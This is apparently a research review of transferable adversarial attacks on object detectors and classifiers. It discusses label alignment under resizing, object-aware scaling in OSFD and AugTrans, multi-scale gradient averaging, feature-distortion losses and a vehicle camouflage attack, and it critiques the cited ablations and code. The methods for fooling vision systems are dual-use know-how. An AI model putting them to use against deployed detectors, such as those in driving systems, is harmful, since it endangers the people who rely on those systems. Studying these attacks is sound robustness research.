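The correction is to move the labels too:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(f(T(x)),\, T_s(y)\big)$$

Liang and Pun call the method Spatial Alignment. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw a random transformation and apply it to the current image.
2. Apply the spatial part of the same transformation to the labels. For a detector, this means recalculating the corners of every box.
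3. Compute the gradient of the loss between the surrogate's output and the moved labels.
4. Repeat for all $N$ copies, average the gradients, and use the average in the momentum update.

Only the second item is new. It costs almost nothing, because it requires no extra pass through the network.

For resizing, the new coordinates are easy to work out. Take the Diversity-Ensemble Method (DEM), which Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) designed for classifiers in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs*. It enlarges an image of side $S$ to a random side $a$, pads it at a random position to a side $S_1$, and shrinks the result back to $S$. With $o$ pixels of padding on the left, a horizontal coordinate $u$ becomes

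$$u' = \left( u \cdot \frac{a}{S} + o \right) \cdot \frac{S}{S_1}$$

The overall scale factor is $a/S_1$, which is at most 1, so objects never end up larger than they started, even though the first step enlarges them.

Some attacks cut the image into blocks and shuffle them. If a cut passes through an object, Liang and Pun split its bounding box. Suppose a 640 × 640 image is cut into four 320 × 320 blocks, and a dog in the top half spans pixels 250 to 400 horizontally. If the attack swaps the top two blocks, the left part of the dog moves to 570–640 and the right part to 0–80. The new label has two boxes marked "dog", at opposite sides of the image.

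The correction relies less on equivariance than the diagnosis does, because the moved box is the right label for the moved object whether or not the detector finds it. But if the detector misses the object, its loss there is already high, so the attacker probably learns little from that resized copy.

### Evidence that alignment is the cause

Liang and Pun also tested semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Segmentation labels have the same problem, because they form a map that must change with the image. The scores below are mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over nine models on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The average without an attack is 66.20, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

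| Attack | Transformation | Old labels | Aligned labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEM | Resizing and padding | 8.25 | 6.59 |
| SIA | A mix of several | 14.20 | 6.61 |
| I-C | Noise, block shuffling, resizing | 30.29 | 14.06 |
| BSR | Block shuffling and rotation | 39.96 | 10.14 |

The attacks in each pair differ only in their labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of alignment. The effect is clearest in the white-box results, where BSR left the surrogate with a score of 38.62 using the old labels and 3.90 using aligned ones. An attacker with full access to a model should be able to ruin its output, and SegPGD, a segmentation attack without these transformations, left a score of only 0.84. Unaligned BSR was therefore using bad gradients, apart from any difficulty with transfer.

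The test is better evidence about spatial changes in general than about resizing. Liang and Pun describe DEM's spatial changes as relatively mild, and alignment lowered its segmentation score by only a fifth. On COCO, with YOLOv5 as surrogate, alignment lowered the detection score after a DEM attack by almost two thirds, from 10.82 to 3.85. The results differ possibly because most pixels of a road or building stay inside their old region after a mild resize, while a small box can lose its label altogether. The images and models differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

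Earlier work had the same problem. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied DIM to segmentation with an update rule that transforms the image but not the label map. They name effective data augmentation as one of two main factors in successful transfer. Liang and Pun read the same results less favourably, and say that adding the transformations sometimes made the attack worse.

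### Limited equivariance

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the transformations small. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*. They attack the feature maps of the backbone instead of the detector's final output, and they rely on a property that they call limited equivariance. If $F$ is the backbone, then

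$$F(T(x)) \approx T(F(x))$$

for "a certain degree" of transformation. The features of a slightly rotated image are roughly the rotated features of the original. Their limits are 7° for rotation and a factor of 1.1 for resizing.

Their loss contains no boxes, so there are no labels to align. It compares the features of the transformed adversarial image with those of the untransformed clean image, so the two are slightly misaligned. Ding and colleagues want this misalignment because the attack suppresses the strong features on an object and amplifies the weaker ones around it, and a small shift helps it reach the surroundings. A large shift would move the object's features out of the region where the loss suppresses them.

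The justification for the approach is a chain of approximations, $F(T(\tilde{x}_0)) \approx T(F(\tilde{x}_0)) \approx T(F(x))$, where $\tilde{x}_0$ is the clean image plus a little random noise. The second approximation holds because detectors tolerate such noise. It applies only at the start of the attack, since later steps are meant to make the adversarial features unlike the clean ones.

Equivariance is likely to break down for larger changes of size. The filters in a convolutional network cover a fixed number of pixels, so a filter that responds to a wheel 20 pixels across may not respond to the same wheel at 40. The architecture does not correct for this, and *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) notes that a network must learn any scale-invariant behaviour from data. Singh and Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, show that features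 from the same layer correspond to different parts of an object at different image sizes. A detector with a feature pyramid may also assign a larger object to a different feature map.

### How far detectors depart from equivariance

Even a one-pixel shift measurably affects a detector's accuracy. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO validation image in a slightly larger black frame at four positions one pixel apart, so nothing was cropped. They then searched for the combination of positions, one per image, that gave the highest overall AP50, and for the combination that gave the lowest. The gap was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet.

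On a sample of 100 images, the gap between RetinaNet's score at the best position for each image and its score at the worst grew from 6.2 points with shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 with shifts of up to 15. The larger range widens the gap partly because it includes 256 positions instead of four, so 21.5 points is not the effect of a typical 15-pixel shift. The unshifted score lies near the middle of the gap. Still, DIM's random padding shifts the image by up to 31 pixels, so an attacker who uses it on a detector averages over predictions that vary in this way. Blurring the features before each reduction in resolution narrowed the one-pixel gap by about 30%.

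*Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) describes a more direct test for resizing. It compares detectors whose backbones combine information from neighbouring positions in different ways. The test scales the input by factors from 0.25 to 3.0, maps the predicted boxes back to the original size, and scores them against the boxes the same detector predicts on the unscaled image. A perfectly equivariant detector would score 100% at every factor. All the backbones were sensitive to shrinking, and one with deformable convolutions, which adapt their sampling points to the image, was the most robust to enlargement. The factors increase in steps of 0.25, so the test doesn't sample between 1.0 and 1.25, the range that DIM and Ding and colleagues use.

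*Visual Accommodation* (2024) presents a module that raises average precision by choosing a scale for each image before detection. This is indirect evidence that detectors are not equivariant to resizing, because the choice of scale would otherwise make no difference.

### Does scale matter more for detection than for classification?

Misaligned labels are an error that the attacker can fix. In their review of earlier attacks, Pandey and colleagues claim that scale invariance itself is particularly important for detection, which could be true even when the labels are aligned.

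The most obvious argument that resizing causes more trouble for attacks on detectors is the range of object sizes that detectors handle. Singh and Davis measured the size of objects relative to the image and found a median of 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO. The smallest tenth of COCO's objects are at or below 0.024 and the largest tenth are at or above 0.472, a ratio of almost 20. A perturbation for a detector has to disrupt the detection of objects of many sizes at once, and these may depend on different feature maps, while one for a classifier usually has to disrupt the recognition of only one large object.

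The detector's input resolution can also vary. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) proposes testing whether adversarial examples made at one input resolution still work after being resized to another. It describes this property as unique to detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN that accept variable sizes. That seems too strong, since many modern classifiers also accept images of different sizes.

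Experiments on segmentation models provide some support. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), attacks generated at multiple scales transferred better to other models. He and colleagues also describe earlier work that attributes the poor transfer of segmentation attacks to the way these models recognise objects at several scales. Detectors also recognise objects at several scales, but neither result comes from a comparison with classifiers.

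*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports that adversarial images made on ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. It attributes this to the detectors cropping objects and classifying them at different resolutions. But the detectors also differed from the classifiers in training data and task, and either difference could explain the failure.

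If large objects supply most of a detector's loss, an attacker who follows the summed gradient will mainly attack large objects, and resizing might help spread the attack to objects of other sizes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Scale Training for Object Detection*, found that only about 52% of COCO's images contain small objects, compared with 83% for large ones, even though small objects are the most numerous. Their training method switches to collages of shrunken images when small objects contribute a low share of the loss, which raised a Faster R-CNN's average precision on small objects from 21.1 to 24.4.

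However, Chen and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss from small objects to match the rest, and the score rose only to 21.4. So, at least in training, the imbalance in the loss explains little by itself. It also isn't clear that each small object contributes less to the loss. The same error in pixels lowers a small box's IoU more than a large box's, so an IoU-based loss is larger for each small candidate, although small objects tend to have fewer candidates.

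Classifiers may not be so different from detectors. Singh and Davis shrank ImageNet images to between 48 and 128 pixels, enlarged them to 224 and gave them to a classifier trained at 224. The more they had shrunk the images, the less accurate the classifier was. Each object still took up the same share of the final image, so this mostly tests blur, but it does show that classifiers are sensitive to resolution.

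Resizing can also weaken attacks on classifiers. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested a version of DIM that shrinks the image slightly and pads it back to its original size. It raised the average success rate on four other ImageNet classifiers by 14.9 percentage points when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it by about 10 points (from 76.0% to 65.7% in one run) when the surrogate had been trained on adversarial examples. The class labels stayed correct throughout, so misalignment cannot explain the drop. Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing distorts the gradient on every surrogate and helps only when the gradient is noisy enough to benefit from averaging. They found that resizing had about four times the effect of the shift from padding. If detectors behave similarly, resizing could weaken attacks made with some surrogates even after the attacker aligns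 the boxes.

Varying the transformations may also matter more than changing the size of objects. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares geometric transformations on classifiers and finds that transfer improves as they become more flexible, up to full changes of perspective. On detectors, Ding and colleagues removed one transformation at a time from their attack on a Faster R-CNN. The average score on the other detectors rose from 3.9 to 4.8 without resizing and to 6.2 without rotation, so rotation helped more, even though it leaves the size of objects unchanged. The two displace objects to a similar degree, since rotation at its 7° limit moves a point by about 12% of its distance from the axis and enlarging by 1.1 moves it by 10%.

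Nobody appears to have run the same resizing attack on classifiers and detectors under matched conditions. Liang and Pun tested no classifiers, and they leave open what causes the difference between the two kinds of task. Jiang and Chen's 14.9 percentage points and Ding and colleagues' 0.9 points of mAP are not comparable. The first is a success rate with resizing and padding as the only transformation. The second is the loss from removing resizing while keeping rotation and blur, in an attack that had already driven the score close to zero.

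A matched test could attack a classification head and a detection head on the same backbone, using the same images, budget, range of sizes and number of gradients. The attacker would align the boxes and measure how much resizing adds in each case. To make the results comparable, the attacker could measure the fraction of labelled objects that each model gets wrong, separately for small, medium and large objects.

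## How can the resizing be fitted to the objects in the image?

DIM draws its resizing factor from the same range for every image. Ding and colleagues' attack, Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD), uses the 1.1 limit mentioned above only as a maximum and picks a smaller factor when the objects are small. Two years later, Pandey and colleagues built AugTrans around a very similar rule.

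### One random box

Each time it resizes the image, OSFD picks one labelled object at random and computes

$$s_h = \min\left(1 + \rho \, \frac{b_h}{I_h},\; s_{max}\right)$$

where $b_h$ is the height of the object's box and $I_h$ is the height of the image. The same formula with widths gives $s_w$. Ding and colleagues set ρ = 0.8 and $s_{max}$ = 1.1. In an image 800 pixels high, a 40-pixel box gives 1.04. A 100-pixel box gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1.1, which is the ceiling, so every larger box gives 1.1 too. The rule therefore only distinguishes between objects that span less than an eighth of the image.

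The factor $s$ is the upper limit on the enlargement. Ding and colleagues' released code enlarges, pads and shrinks each copy as DEM does, so objects end up between $1/s$ and 1 times their original size. With $s$ = 1.1, they shrink by up to 9%.

The formula also limits how far the chosen object can move. The padding is at most $(s_h - 1) I_h \le \rho \, b_h$, so the object shifts vertically by less than 0.8 of its height. This limit matters because OSFD's loss compares feature maps position by position, but it applies only to the chosen object. When OSFD chooses a large object in an 800-pixel image, a small object near the edge can move by up to 73 pixels, which may be several times its width.

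OSFD combines resizing with rotation and what the paper calls Gaussian blur. It rotates the image by up to 7° around a point near the centre of an object or of the image. Instead of blurring, the released code adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The paper also describes rotation and resizing as parallel, but the code makes one copy that it only rotates and another that it rotates and then resizes.

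The code also has a bug. It passes the rotation limit and ρ to its functions under names the functions don't use, so the defaults of 10° and 1.0 apply instead of 7° and 0.8. If Ding and colleagues ran their experiments with this version, the ceiling of 1.1 took effect at a tenth of the image rather than an eighth.

### What each part of OSFD adds

Ding and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using a Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and 2,000 VOC images. The scores below are AP50:95 on a scale from 0 to 100.

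| Version of OSFD | Mean of seven other detectors | YOLOX alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three parts | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Without noise ("blur") | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| Without resizing | 4.8 | 16.5 |
| Without rotation | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| Without any of them | 19.5 | 50.1 |

Removing each of the three parts alone lowers the result by 0.7, 0.9 and 2.3 points, or 3.9 in total, but removing them all together lowers it by 15.6. The parts can evidently compensate for one another, so the small loss without resizing doesn't mean resizing has little effect by itself.

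Another result in the paper suggests that ordinary resizing, with no information about the objects, accounts for most of the effect. Ding and colleagues replaced all three parts with their version of DIM, which uses the same enlarging, padding and shrinking, with a fixed ceiling of 1.1 by default. The mean score was 5.8, so DIM achieved 13.7 of the 15.6 points.

The remaining 1.9 points could come from the rotation, the noise, the second copy per step or the fitting to object size. Isolating the effect of the fitting would require a run of the full attack with $s$ fixed at 1.1, which the ablation doesn't include. The effect might be small, because an object at COCO's median relative size of 0.106 (measured by Singh and Davis) would get a ceiling of 1.085, and VOC has fewer small objects than COCO.

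### The three largest boxes

AugTrans takes the three largest objects by area, averages their heights, and divides by the height of the image to get $r_h$. The factor is then

$$s_h = (1 + r_h \, \rho_h)(1 + \zeta_h)$$

with $\rho_h$ drawn from 0.2 to 0.5 and the jitter $\zeta_h$ from −0.1 to 0.1. The width gets its own $r_w$, $\rho_w$ and $\zeta_w$. Pandey and colleagues chose three objects because the largest three usually make up 68% to 75% of the total object area.

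Each altered copy can involve the following changes:

1. Rotation around the centre of the image, a random point or the centre of an object. The limit grows from 8° at the start of the attack to 12° at the end.
2. Resizing by $s_h$ and $s_w$, followed by a random crop if the image is now too large, or by padding with a mirror image of its edges if it is too small.
3. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, plus 1% of pixels set to black or white.

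The attack averages the gradient over ten copies per step and takes 160 steps, so it computes 1,600 gradients per image. The paper is unclear about how often the attack resizes the copies. The method section describes applying all the changes in sequence, but the settings specify two randomly chosen changes per copy, which would leave some copies at their original scale.

Pandey and colleagues call the use of object information in the transformations their key innovation. They do not cite the OSFD paper, although they compare AugTrans with another attack by several of the same researchers. The two designs have a lot in common:

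| | OSFD | AugTrans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size that sets the factor | One random box | Mean of the three largest boxes |
| ρ | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5, drawn at random |
| Ceiling | 1.1 | None |
| Extra jitter | None | ±10% |
| Usual effect on objects | Shrinks them | Enlarges them |
| Rotation limit | 7° | 8° to 12° |

The last step of the resizing makes the biggest difference. The formulas for OSFD and AugTrans look almost the same, but OSFD shrinks the padded image back to its original size, which makes the objects smaller, while AugTrans crops the enlarged image, which leaves them larger.

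### How much the scale varies

At ρ = 0.35, the middle of AugTrans's range, a scene with $r$ = 0.5 gets a factor of 1.175 before jitter, and a scene with $r$ = 0.05 gets 1.0175. In the second case, a 32-pixel object grows to 32.6 pixels. The full ranges are:

| Relative size $r$ | Factor before jitter | Factor with jitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.10 to 1.25 | 0.99 to 1.375 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 to 1.025 | 0.91 to 1.13 |

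In scenes with small objects, the part of the formula that depends on the objects hardly changes the scale. Almost all the variation comes from the jitter, which has the same range for every image.

Both attacks also apply a single pair of factors to the whole image. Suppose a street photograph 1,000 pixels wide contains a bus 500 pixels wide, two cars of 100 pixels each and a traffic light of 15. For AugTrans, $r_w$ is 0.233, which gives a factor of 1.082 at ρ = 0.35. The traffic light doesn't affect either value, and it grows to 16.2 pixels. OSFD uses the traffic light in a quarter of its draws, and the maximum factor then falls to 1.012. In both attacks the bus remains 33 times as wide as the light.

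### Is this scale invariance?

Pandey and colleagues say that their resizing forces the attack to target scale-invariant features, but "tolerance of mild resizing" would be more accurate than "scale invariance". The largest factor in the table above is about 1.5 times the smallest, whereas the relative sizes of COCO's objects differ almost 20-fold between the smallest and largest tenths. In a feature pyramid with the cut-offs given earlier, a 32-pixel object would have to grow to 3.5 times its size to leave the finest map. Even a target detector that takes images at 640 pixels instead of 800 shrinks objects to 0.8 of their size, which is outside the range of both attacks.

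"Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors" limits the resizing of small objects to keep the transformation semantically plausible, which means that the resulting image is likely enough among natural images with the same arrangement of objects. In the paper's example, cars 100 metres away are 50 pixels wide. Doubling the scale would make them 100 pixels wide at the same apparent distance, which would look unrealistic, and an attack could then exploit the distortion instead of a weakness that detectors share.

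I don't find this convincing, because enlarging the whole image enlarges the road and the buildings too. The result looks like the same scene through a longer lens. Uniform enlargement also preserves aspect ratios, so Pandey and colleagues' warning about unrealistic aspect ratios doesn't apply to it. Their own jitter can change aspect ratios by up to 22%. They also don't compute the likelihood in their definition, because it has no closed form.

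Singh and Davis, by contrast, enlarge images when training detectors so that small objects reach a size the network handles well. At each resolution, they ignore objects that have become too large or too small. This gave an average precision of 21.4 on small objects, compared with 19.5 for ordinary training at several resolutions. An attacker could similarly enlarge scenes with small objects the most and count only the objects of suitable size in each copy.

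*MAA* (2025), which attacks models that process images and text together, also supports using larger factors. The attack worked best when it enlarged images by 1.25 to 2 times and did worse beyond 2, possibly because the enlarged details became too blurred. Those models don't output boxes, so the best range for detectors may differ.

Misaligned labels are a better reason for caution with small objects. Pandey and colleagues list steps for transforming the image and then computing the loss, but none for moving the boxes. If the boxes stay in place, a large factor would separate small objects from their labels. But Spatial Alignment fixes this by moving the boxes with the image, and Liang and Pun point out that attacks on classifiers rely on larger transformations than OSFD allows. It would be useful to know whether fitting the factor to the objects still helps once the boxes are aligned.

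The right amount of resizing may also depend on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen propose a switch that turns resizing on or off according to how consistent the surrogate's gradients are around the clean image. They tested it only on classifiers. It worked on ImageNet but gave the correct setting for only three of seven surrogates on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images on which resizing had little effect anyway.

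### Balancing the loss across objects

A few objects can still dominate the gradient after resizing. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) notes that the loss of one object can grow without limit during an attack, and that a class with many objects can outweigh the others. It therefore maximises the loss of each object jointly. Li and colleagues add that a perturbation budget for the whole image can leave a small car covered in visible changes, so they also control the perturbation of each object separately.

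AugTrans uses an exponent instead. Its loss is

$$J = J_{class}^{\,0.8} + J_{box} + 2 J_{object}^{\,0.8} + J_{proposal}$$

where the last two terms come from the region proposal network and measure errors in objectness and in the proposed boxes. By the chain rule, the exponent multiplies a term's gradient by $0.8 \, J^{-0.2}$. That is 1.27 for a loss of 0.1 and 0.50 for a loss of 10, a ratio of about 2.5. Pandey and colleagues conclude that objects the attack has barely affected get 2.5 times the weight of objects it has already fooled.

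The formula doesn't balance individual objects, because the exponent applies to the whole classification term. If two objects have losses of 0.1 and 10 and the term is their sum, the exponent multiplies both gradients by the same factor, $0.8 \times 10.1^{-0.2}$, or 0.50. It then changes only the balance between the terms and between the ten copies. To balance objects, the exponent would have to apply to each object's loss before the summation.

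Even then, the correction would be partial. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's raw score has a magnitude of $1 - e^{-J}$, which is 0.095 at a loss of 0.1 and almost 1 at a loss of 10. The fooled object's gradient is therefore 10.5 times as large as the other object's, and the exponent would reduce that ratio to about 4.2. Dense Adversary Generation goes further and drops fooled candidates altogether.

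Pandey and colleagues report that the exponent improved transferability by 37% and cut the variance between categories by 51%. They also removed whole terms from the loss and measured AP50 on VOC with YOLOv5s as the target. The full attack reduced AP50 to 18.0, compared with 38.4 without the objectness term, 24.3 without the classification term, and 22.0 without box regression.

### AugTrans's ablations

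Pandey and colleagues tested the augmentations in two ways, both on COCO with a Faster R-CNN as surrogate and YOLOv5s as target. In the first test, they added the parts one after another:

| Version | AP50:95 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging over transformations only | 13.2 | |
| + rotation | 10.8 | −2.4 |
| + resizing fitted to the boxes | 7.5 | −3.3 |
| + noise | 6.1 | −1.4 |
| Full pipeline | 2.06 | −4.04 |

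The largest gain comes in the last row, after all three named parts are in place. The paper doesn't identify what that row adds.

In the second test, they added each part to the baseline separately. Resizing lowered the score by 3.1 points, rotation by 2.2 and noise by 0.9. But the baseline here is 32.6, which is YOLOv5s's score with no attack. On these figures, the attack with resizing barely works, leaving a score of 29.5, whereas in the first test the baseline attack alone lowers the score to 13.2.

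The paper then gives the full pipeline's gain as 5.34 points and claims synergy on the grounds that this exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but that sum is 6.2, which is larger. A gain of 5.34 ending at 2.06 also implies a third baseline, 7.40. From the other two baselines, 13.2 and 32.6, the gain would be 11.14 or 30.54 points, and neither fits the paper's statement that the synergy adds 23%.

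Resizing beats rotation in both tests, the reverse of the order in OSFD's ablation. This is weak evidence because the baselines conflict and each setting was run only once. Neither test compares the fitted factor with a random factor of similar size, so they can't show that the information about objects causes the improvement.

### Predicted boxes instead of true ones

An attacker with a new photograph has no labelled boxes. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran the surrogate on the clean image and used its detections with a confidence above 0.5 to set the resizing and the rotation centres. The scores are AP50:95:

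| Target and dataset | True boxes | Predicted boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| DETR, COCO | 2.8 | 2.42 |
| DINO, COCO | 5.4 | 6.26 |
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 8.2 | 7.48 |

DINO here is a transformer detector related to DETR. Predicted boxes did slightly better in three of the four cases. Pandey and colleagues suggest that small errors in the boxes may act as regularisation, but each case was run only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

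The formula is also insensitive to such errors. If the surrogate overestimates $r$ as 0.55 instead of 0.5, the factor at ρ = 0.35 rises only from 1.175 to 1.1925, a change well within the jitter. The attack may not depend much on the boxes, which would also be true if fitting the factor to the objects contributed little. Running AugTrans with $r$ fixed at the dataset's average would distinguish the two explanations.

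Pandey and colleagues conclude that AugTrans doesn't need true annotations. However, they describe replacing the true boxes only in the resizing and rotation, and say that the rest of the optimisation stays the same. The loss also needs labels, and unless those came from the surrogate too, the test shows only that the augmentations don't need true boxes.

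## How do attacks combine features from several scales?

Resizing the image by a few per cent, as OSFD and AugTrans do, is only one way to bring scale into an attack. A backbone already computes feature maps at several resolutions, and an attacker can use several of them in the same step. The phrase "multi-scale feature aggregation" covers three different procedures:

- averaging gradients over copies of the image at different resolutions
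- adding up a loss on the features over several stages of the backbone
- weighting layers, or locations within them, by how much they contribute to a detection

### Averaging gradients over resolutions

Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, make the copies with a Segmented Gaussian Pyramid (SGP). This is a pyramid of images, not of feature maps. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

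1. Blur the current image with a 5 × 5 Gaussian kernel, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
2. Make three smaller copies of the result. One keeps every other row and column, one keeps every other row, and one keeps every other column.
3. Take the copy that lost both rows and columns, and repeat the first two operations on it to get the next layer of the pyramid.
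4. Enlarge all the copies to the original size, compute the gradient through each, and average these gradients with that of the unaltered image.

The average then goes into the usual momentum update. A pyramid of $m$ layers gives $3m - 2$ versions of the image, or seven at the recommended $m = 3$.

The last operation enlarges each copy back to the original size. An object 100 pixels wide shrinks to 50 pixels in a half-resolution copy, but it is 100 pixels wide again, and blurrier, when the surrogate receives it. SGP therefore averages over amounts of blur, not object sizes. As with SIM, the object would stay on the same level of a feature pyramid and its box label would stay correct, so SGP would not need Spatial Alignment.

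All the targets in the tests were defended ImageNet classifiers. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SGP fooled seven of them 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 22.9% for SIM and 13.0% for DIM. Blur may be particularly useful against defences because backpropagating through it smooths the gradient, and a smooth perturbation is probably harder to filter out. Adding DIM's random resizing to SGP raised the average to 46.0%, so the two methods seem to do different things.

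Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, do change the size of objects. Their attack, Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID), makes $N = 20$ copies per step and shrinks copy $n$ by the factor

$$1 - \beta \, \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

SID scales copies of the image by factors from 0.995 down to 0.90, pads each copy back to the original size at a random position, flips some copies horizontally, and averages the gradients.

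Before shrinking a copy, SID also cuts it into four blocks and alters each with probability 0.5. To alter a block, it shrinks the whole image to the block's size and mixes the two, either by averaging them or by combining the block's coarse structure with the small image's fine detail. Each block has half the side length of the image, so the small image shows every object at half its size, a much larger change of scale than the 10% shrinkage that Zhou and colleagues call multi-scale.

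SID was also tested only on ImageNet classifiers. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and 20 copies for each attack, SID fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet 52.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for SIA and 29.3% for BSR. All three exceeded 95% on the undefended Inception v4. On a detector, the half-size objects would have no boxes, so the attack would make the detector more confident about them, as happens with misaligned labels, unless the attacker added a box for each one.

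In one ablation, Zhou and colleagues compared their shrinking, without the block mixing, against a "fixed-scale" DIM with the same number of copies, and the shrinking transferred better. Despite its name, the fixed-scale DIM also resizes the image at random, so both attacks cover several scales, and the result shows only that evenly spaced shrinking beat random enlargement. To test whether several scales work better than one, a control would need to shrink all 20 copies by the same factor and vary only their positions.

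### How much comes from the number of copies?

SGP computes seven gradients per step, more than SIM or DIM, which may explain some of its lead. Guo and colleagues varied the number of layers and found that success rose up to about three layers and then levelled off. But each layer adds three copies as well as a lower resolution, so this result doesn't separate the effect of extra copies from that of lower resolution.

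Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, compared six attacks using equal numbers of copies and a ResNet-18 classifier as the surrogate. Raising the number of copies from 10 to 101 increased SID's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.7% to 96.2%. (For 21 copies, the paper gives SID both 89.0% and 93.2%, and only the higher figure fits this trend.) OPS, the weakest attack with 10 copies, rose from 79.8% to 94.0%, a higher success rate than any of the six attacks reached with 10 copies.

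On this target, then, computing more gradients can make up for a worse transformation, but it did not on a vision transformer. There, Liu and colleagues' own attack, which stretches parts of the image and changes its perspective, reached 63.0% with ten copies, while SIA reached 51.9% with 101.

### Adding up a loss over the backbone's stages

A backbone such as ResNet-50 has four stages, and each works at half the resolution of the one before. OSFD computes a loss directly on the output of the stages. If $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th value in the output of stage $i$, and that output has $N_i$ values, the attack maximises

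$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \big( F_{ij}(T(x_{adv})) - k \, F_{ij}(x) \big)^2$$

where $T$ is the random rotation, resizing and noise, and Ding and colleagues set $k = 3$. The attack therefore pushes the features of the transformed adversarial image away from three times the clean features.

The factor $k$ decides which features go up and which go down. For a single feature with adversarial value $a$ and clean value $c$, the derivative of the squared difference is $2(a - kc)$. The attack lowers $a$ if it is below $kc$ and raises it if it is above. Suppose a row of four cells crosses the right-hand edge of an object, and $T$ moves the image content one cell to the right:

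| | Object | Object | Edge | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean value, $c$ | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Value after the shift, $a$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Derivative with $k = 1$ | 0 | 0 | +12 | +8 |
| Derivative with $k = 3$ | −40 | −40 | −4 | +8 |

With $k = 1$, the attack leaves the middle of the object unchanged and strengthens everything near its edge. With $k = 3$, it strongly suppresses the object. The 4 in the last cell is the edge response, which the attack amplifies because it has moved onto background where the clean value is zero. Later layers of the detector then receive weak evidence where the object is and stronger evidence just around it.

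The amplification depends on the transformation. Without it, $a$ starts out close to $c$, the derivative is about $-4c$ everywhere, and the attack suppresses every feature in proportion to its strength. Ding and colleagues use this to explain why OSFD transferred poorly when they removed all three parts of $T$.

The paper describes an older attack, NRDM, as the case $k = 1$. When both attacks used DIM as the transformation and a Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, the other detectors' average score was 14.7 under NRDM and 5.8 under the attack with $k = 3$. The effect on the boxes also varies with object size. On a large object, the strongest features often belong to one part, such as a head, and the attack tends to break the box into several smaller ones. On a small object, the strongest features represent the whole object, so the attack tends to remove the box and add others nearby. These observations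 come from example images, and the paper gives no scores by object size.

### Why OSFD divides by the number of values

For an 800 × 800 image, the stages of ResNet-50 have very different numbers of values:

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 × 200 | 256 | 10,240,000 |
| 2 | 100 × 100 | 512 | 5,120,000 |
| 3 | 50 × 50 | 1,024 | 2,560,000 |
| 4 | 25 × 25 | 2,048 | 1,280,000 |

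From one stage to the next, the number of positions falls to a quarter and the number of channels doubles, so the number of values halves. The coarsest stage therefore has one-eighth as many values as the finest. If the squared differences were equally large on average in every stage, the finest stage would contribute 8/15 (53%) of a plain sum and the coarsest only 7%. Dividing each stage's sum by $N_i$ turns it into an average, so each stage would contribute 25%.

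This balance is only approximate, because the loss squares the differences. A stage whose features are typically three times as large would still contribute nine times as much.

The division also doesn't balance large and small objects. An object 32 pixels across covers 8 × 8 of the 40,000 positions in the finest stage and 1 of the 625 in the coarsest, which is 0.16% in both. An object 400 pixels across covers 25% in both. With equally strong features, the large object would get about 156 times the weight of the small one at every stage, so adding more stages to the loss doesn't change the ratio.

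### Weighting features by their importance to a detection

OSFD gives every value in a stage the same weight. The Multi-layer Feature-aware Attack (MFA), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MFA*, designed for detectors, weights each value by its effect on the detector's output. It produces a camouflage pattern for a car instead of a perturbation for one image, so there is no budget ε, and one pattern has to work from many viewpoints. Each training step does the following:

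1. Render a 3D model of the car with the current pattern, and paste it into a scene from CARLA, a driving simulator.
2. Run the surrogate, YOLOv3, and keep the boxes that match the car after duplicate removal.
3. Compute the gradient of each box's score with respect to every value in the chosen feature layers. The score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability.
4. Change the pattern to reduce the loss below, plus a small penalty for abrupt colour changes.

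$$J = \sum_{l \in L} \sum \left| \Delta_l \odot F_l \right|$$

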